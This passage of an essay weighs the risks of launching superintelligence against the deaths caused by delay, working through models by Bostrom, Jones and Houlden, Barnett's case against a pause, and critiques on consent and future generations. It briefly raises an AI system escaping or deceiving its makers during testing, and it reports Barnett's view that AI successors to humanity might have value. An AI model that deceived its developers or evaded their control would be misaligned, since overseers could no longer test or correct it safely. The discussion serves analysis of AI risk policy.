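which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Average years left if the launch succeeds | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 80 | 1,400 | 94% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 55 | 60 | 8% |

The 97% and 33% are Bostrom's cases, and the other two rows allow for medical progress without superintelligence. In the second row, other medicine doubles the time people have left, and the limit hardly moves. In the last row, ordinary research and specialised AI give people 55 of the 60 years, so superintelligence adds only five and the limit falls to about 8%. Progress without superintelligence therefore matters a great deal if superintelligence would bring gains of the size medicine has brought before, but little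 if superintelligence would end ageing and nothing else could. The drugs that AI has helped to design so far provide no evidence either way about ageing.

The 97% is only the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy on Bostrom's assumptions. It is easy to misread, especially because a table in the paper is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". When a critic objected, Bostrom answered that he was not offering 97% as an acceptable risk. The model leaves out a lot, including who gains and who loses, and Bostrom warns in the paper that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

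A critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability that everyone dies stand for the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. That is reasonable, but in saying so he concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether the gamble is justified. The extinction gamble is also worse than the lottery in one respect, because nobody is left to carry on if it fails.

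### How long to wait

Few people who want a pause want it to last for ever, so the choice between now and never leaves out the option they favour. Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p and shrinks at a rate r, so after t years it is p × e^(−rt). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

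t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Launch at once if the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
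| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die during that year but would otherwise have survived the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, it falls to 19% after 9.4 years. Another year would then cut it by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. That loss is also about 2% of people, so the gain from waiting no longer exceeds it. The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work reduces the risk little each year and very fast work is soon finished.

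The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Only about 0.76% of the world's people die each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5%, because most people are young or middle-aged and have decades left to live. In the example, 21% of today's population dies during the 9.4 years, when the actual figure would be nearer 7%. With a death rate of 0.76%, the optimal wait under the same formula lasts until the risk is down to about 6%, not 19%. That rate is too low for a wait of several decades, since today's population will die faster as it ages. But for the delays people are discussing, Bostrom's simple formula is biased towards haste.

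### Discounting and diminishing returns

Most of the benefit in these models lies centuries away, and many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. Applying that rate to the choice between now and never lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. In the timing example, it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

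Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it to start soon. If that life would be twice as good, the 44% rises to 72%.

People may also value their tenth century of life less than their next decade. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He uses a measure of this reluctance from health economics, which implies that a person would want roughly a 60% chance of winning before accepting such a gamble. Including this measure makes the best waits somewhat longer without changing the general picture. But researchers estimated it from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

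### A short pause before deployment

In Bostrom's fullest model, the wait has two parts. The first lasts until developers have a system that could become superintelligent, and the second is a deliberate pause before they put it to full use. He expects safety work to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its abilities to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk shrinks at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, and eventually 2%, as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

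On these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios it is even better to speed up the first part to reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing.

The advice depends on two assumptions that can't be checked with the model. The first is that there would be a windfall, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no data. The second is that the danger begins only at launch. If a system could escape or deceive its makers during testing, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward, and the pause might come too late. The developers would also have to be able to pause, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which limits how long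 it could pause alone.

He worries more about pauses that go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during a halt, so that progress afterwards came dangerously fast. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Earlier moratoria offer mixed evidence on this last point. The halt on gene splicing ended within eight months, while the smallpox laboratories show that officials can keep postponing a decision for decades.

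### The price of one year

A simpler calculation doesn't require a model of safety progress. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.24%, to prevent as many expected deaths as it allows.

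This is the most deaths that a year's delay could lead to at today's rate, because no technology can prevent more deaths than occur. The time new drugs spend in trials does not change the result much, because a year's delay pushes every later cure back by a year, whether the cures would have come at once or over several decades.

Counting years of life can lower the break-even point. Most people who die are old, and ordinary cures might give them ten more years each, whereas extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. If superintelligence raised the average time left from 40 years to 50, a year's delay would lose about 620 million years of life, and extinction would destroy 410 billion. The break-even point would then be about 0.15 percentage points. If superintelligence ended ageing, an 80-year-old would lose as many years as a child, and the break-even point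 would return to 0.76.

| What superintelligence would do | What the sum counts | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every cancer death and no others | Deaths | 0.12 points |
| Give people ten more years on average | Years of life | 0.15 points |
| Prevent every death | Deaths | 0.76 points |
| End ageing | Years of life | 0.76 points |
| End ageing and make life twice as good | Years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted at 3% | 2.2 points |

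The last row is the strongest case for haste. In that scenario, a year of waiting hurts everyone, not only those who die, because they all spend that year in the worse kind of life.

The benefit of a year of safety work depends on the initial risk. If the risk is 20% and the year's work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, which justifies the delay in every row but the last. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth lowers it by only 0.2 points, which justifies the delay only in the first two rows. People who think extinction is unlikely can therefore coherently oppose a delay even if they agree that safety work is useful.

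People of different ages also have conflicting interests, which these averages hide. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But a woman with two years to live, for example, gains nothing from an early launch if the drug she needs then spends five years in trials.

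### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate ordinary jobs with AI, has made the most detailed argument that too many lives would be lost to a pause. In one exchange he supposed that the risk of catastrophe was 2% and that a ten-year pause would halve it. He estimated that about 68 million people would die in an average year of the pause, or 680 million in all. The pause would therefore lose around 8.3% of everyone alive to remove a 1% risk of catastrophe. On the same assumptions, he said, the deaths would outweigh the reduction in risk even if the pause lasted only two years.

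The arithmetic is right, but it assumes AI would prevent every death on Earth. If only one death in ten were preventable by AI but not by other medicine, the ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.83% of the population, and on Barnett's own figures it would be worthwhile. The result also depends on how much a pause reduces the risk. Barnett has said he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. His opponent in that exchange granted that a pause is not worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk by less than about one point and future people count for nothing. They mostly disagreed about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

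Barnett thinks a pause would reduce the risk very little. He considers extinction unlikely, and he argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, a process that a pause would interrupt for AI. He has a point about everyday faults in AI products. But engineers could learn from aeroplane crashes because they were still alive to investigate them, and an AI disaster of the kind at issue here might leave nobody alive to do so.

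He also denies that the medicine can be separated from the danger. He argues that AI agents that can do any kind of work would speed up research most, but that the same breadth makes them risky. He expects specialised systems such as AlphaFold to do much less for health, since medical progress also depends on manufacturing, supply chains and a richer economy. If he is right, a halt on general AI would give up a large part of the benefit, which makes the break-even calculation more important but doesn't change its result.

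### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also carries a fixed chance each year of ending humanity. Society decides how long to run it.

The decision depends on how much people value a year of life. In the United States the usual figure is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year gives each person an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%, so it is worth doing. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should never switch the AI on. As people grow richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more, so even at a 1% risk society should eventually switch the AI off.

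The timing depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion and measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| Risk aversion (γ) | How long to run the AI at a 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
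|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and he presents the model as a way to see which considerations matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later study of the same trade-off, reaches the same conclusion as Jones about risk aversion. It finds that when the measure of risk aversion is above 1, a planner who wants the best for society should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

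In Jones's model, cautious people would accept very little risk of extinction in exchange for greater wealth, but they would accept a large risk if AI greatly reduced ordinary mortality. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods, and they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of death. The case for taking big risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medicine, and on whether the cures require the dangerous systems.

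In Jones's first model, the only way to reduce the risk is to switch the AI off. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model and includes the option to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing, and the corrected version showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases the original had missed. Small changes to these models can evidently reverse their conclusions.

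Society can also pay to make AI safer, with or without a delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that the value Americans usually place on life implies each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. If spending can reduce the risk as much as a delay would, patients need not wait as long for cures.

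### Whose preferences, and whose consent

Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He calls the omission "shockingly elitist". He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. The Nuremberg Code's rule on consent raises the same difficulty for flu research. Häggström instead asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

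A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it would not be consent as surgeons use the word, because people who voted against taking the risk would still face it. Healthy people might also vote for a long delay that dying people would never have agreed to. That is a reason to hear from patients before deciding, but it doesn't entitle them to accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

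Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. If the average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse would be worth accepting for a life of 1,000 years, he thinks they would be baffled by the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. People want their children to live, and many would like humanity to go on after them. Bostrom argues that love for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. That may be right about living relatives, but it leaves out any wish for later generations to exist.

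### Does a delay harm the sick?

Barnett makes a more careful version of Andreessen's claim that preventing a life-saving AI is murder. He argues that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government harms patients in the same way when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine.

Barnett's opponents answer that the disease kills the patient, and that a delay only withholds a benefit. On this view, a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has harmed nobody, unlike a factory that releases a carcinogen. Barnett can fairly reply that a legal pause would force other people to stop, which a scientist's retirement does not.

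But the surgeon in his example endangers no one else. Suppose the operation released a gas that might kill everybody in the street. A police officer who stopped the operation would do the patient great harm, but few people would say that the officer had wronged the patient, because nobody is entitled to treatment that puts strangers in such danger. Whether a pause resembles the gunman or the police officer therefore depends on how dangerous the AI is, which is what people were already arguing about.

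The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one can still affect the calculation. If causing a death is worse, deaths from AI should count for more than deaths from delay. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points, rather than the 0.76 required if the two are equally bad. On either view, deaths from delay still count, even if they are described as a withheld benefit.

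### People who do not exist yet

All these figures leave out future generations, and including them changes the result more than any other choice. The change is large even without the astronomical numbers that philosophers sometimes use. If only one further generation of the same size counts equally, extinction loses twice as many lives, and the break-even point for a year's delay falls from 0.76 points to 0.38. If 99 further generations count, it falls below 0.01.

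In Bostrom's own timing model, even a mild concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait before launching AI. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, people would have the longest expected lives if the launch came after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

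Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, when he showed that if future people count fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. He says he left future people out of the new paper to study one consideration at a time. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. It is normal in philosophy to work out what a single assumption implies, but a politician might remember only the surgery analogy and not the assumption behind it.

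Barnett answers those who count future people by arguing that nobody would start a terrible war for benefits expected in a billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. He also objects that if future people are numerous enough, the billions alive today count for almost nothing by this reasoning. He adds that extinction by AI would differ from extinction by asteroid, because the AI systems would survive and might build a civilisation of their own. In his view, regarding that civilisation as worthless merely because it is not human would be a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

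His first two objections are good ones against calculations that cover billions of years, but they have little force against someone who counts only the next few generations, because predicting that extinction would prevent those generations from being born doesn't require a long-range forecast. The third depends on whether such AI systems would be conscious and would care about anything worthwhile, and nobody knows either. Even if both were true, many people would still mind a great deal if human beings died out. Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time.

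### Amodei's extra year or two

When Häggström criticised Bostrom's paper, he also criticised Amodei, whose essays he read as a case for pressing ahead. He feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to go faster. In September 2026, however, Amodei called for slower development and "an extra year or two", even though, on his own forecast, the extra time would delay cures and some patients would die waiting.

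Cancer kills about 10 million people each year. If the 95% fall in deaths he had predicted could come only from AI, a two-year delay would result in nearly 19 million more deaths. Counting deaths alone, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.23 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all deaths, not just those from cancer, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 points.

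Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more does not need great faith in safety research to think that two years of it could reduce the risk enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could not accept the delay on the higher figure for the reduction needed, because even removing the risk completely would lower it by only one percentage point. The pauses Bostrom considers best are often about as long as the one Amodei wants, but Bostrom would save the time for the last stage, when researchers have the finished system to study.
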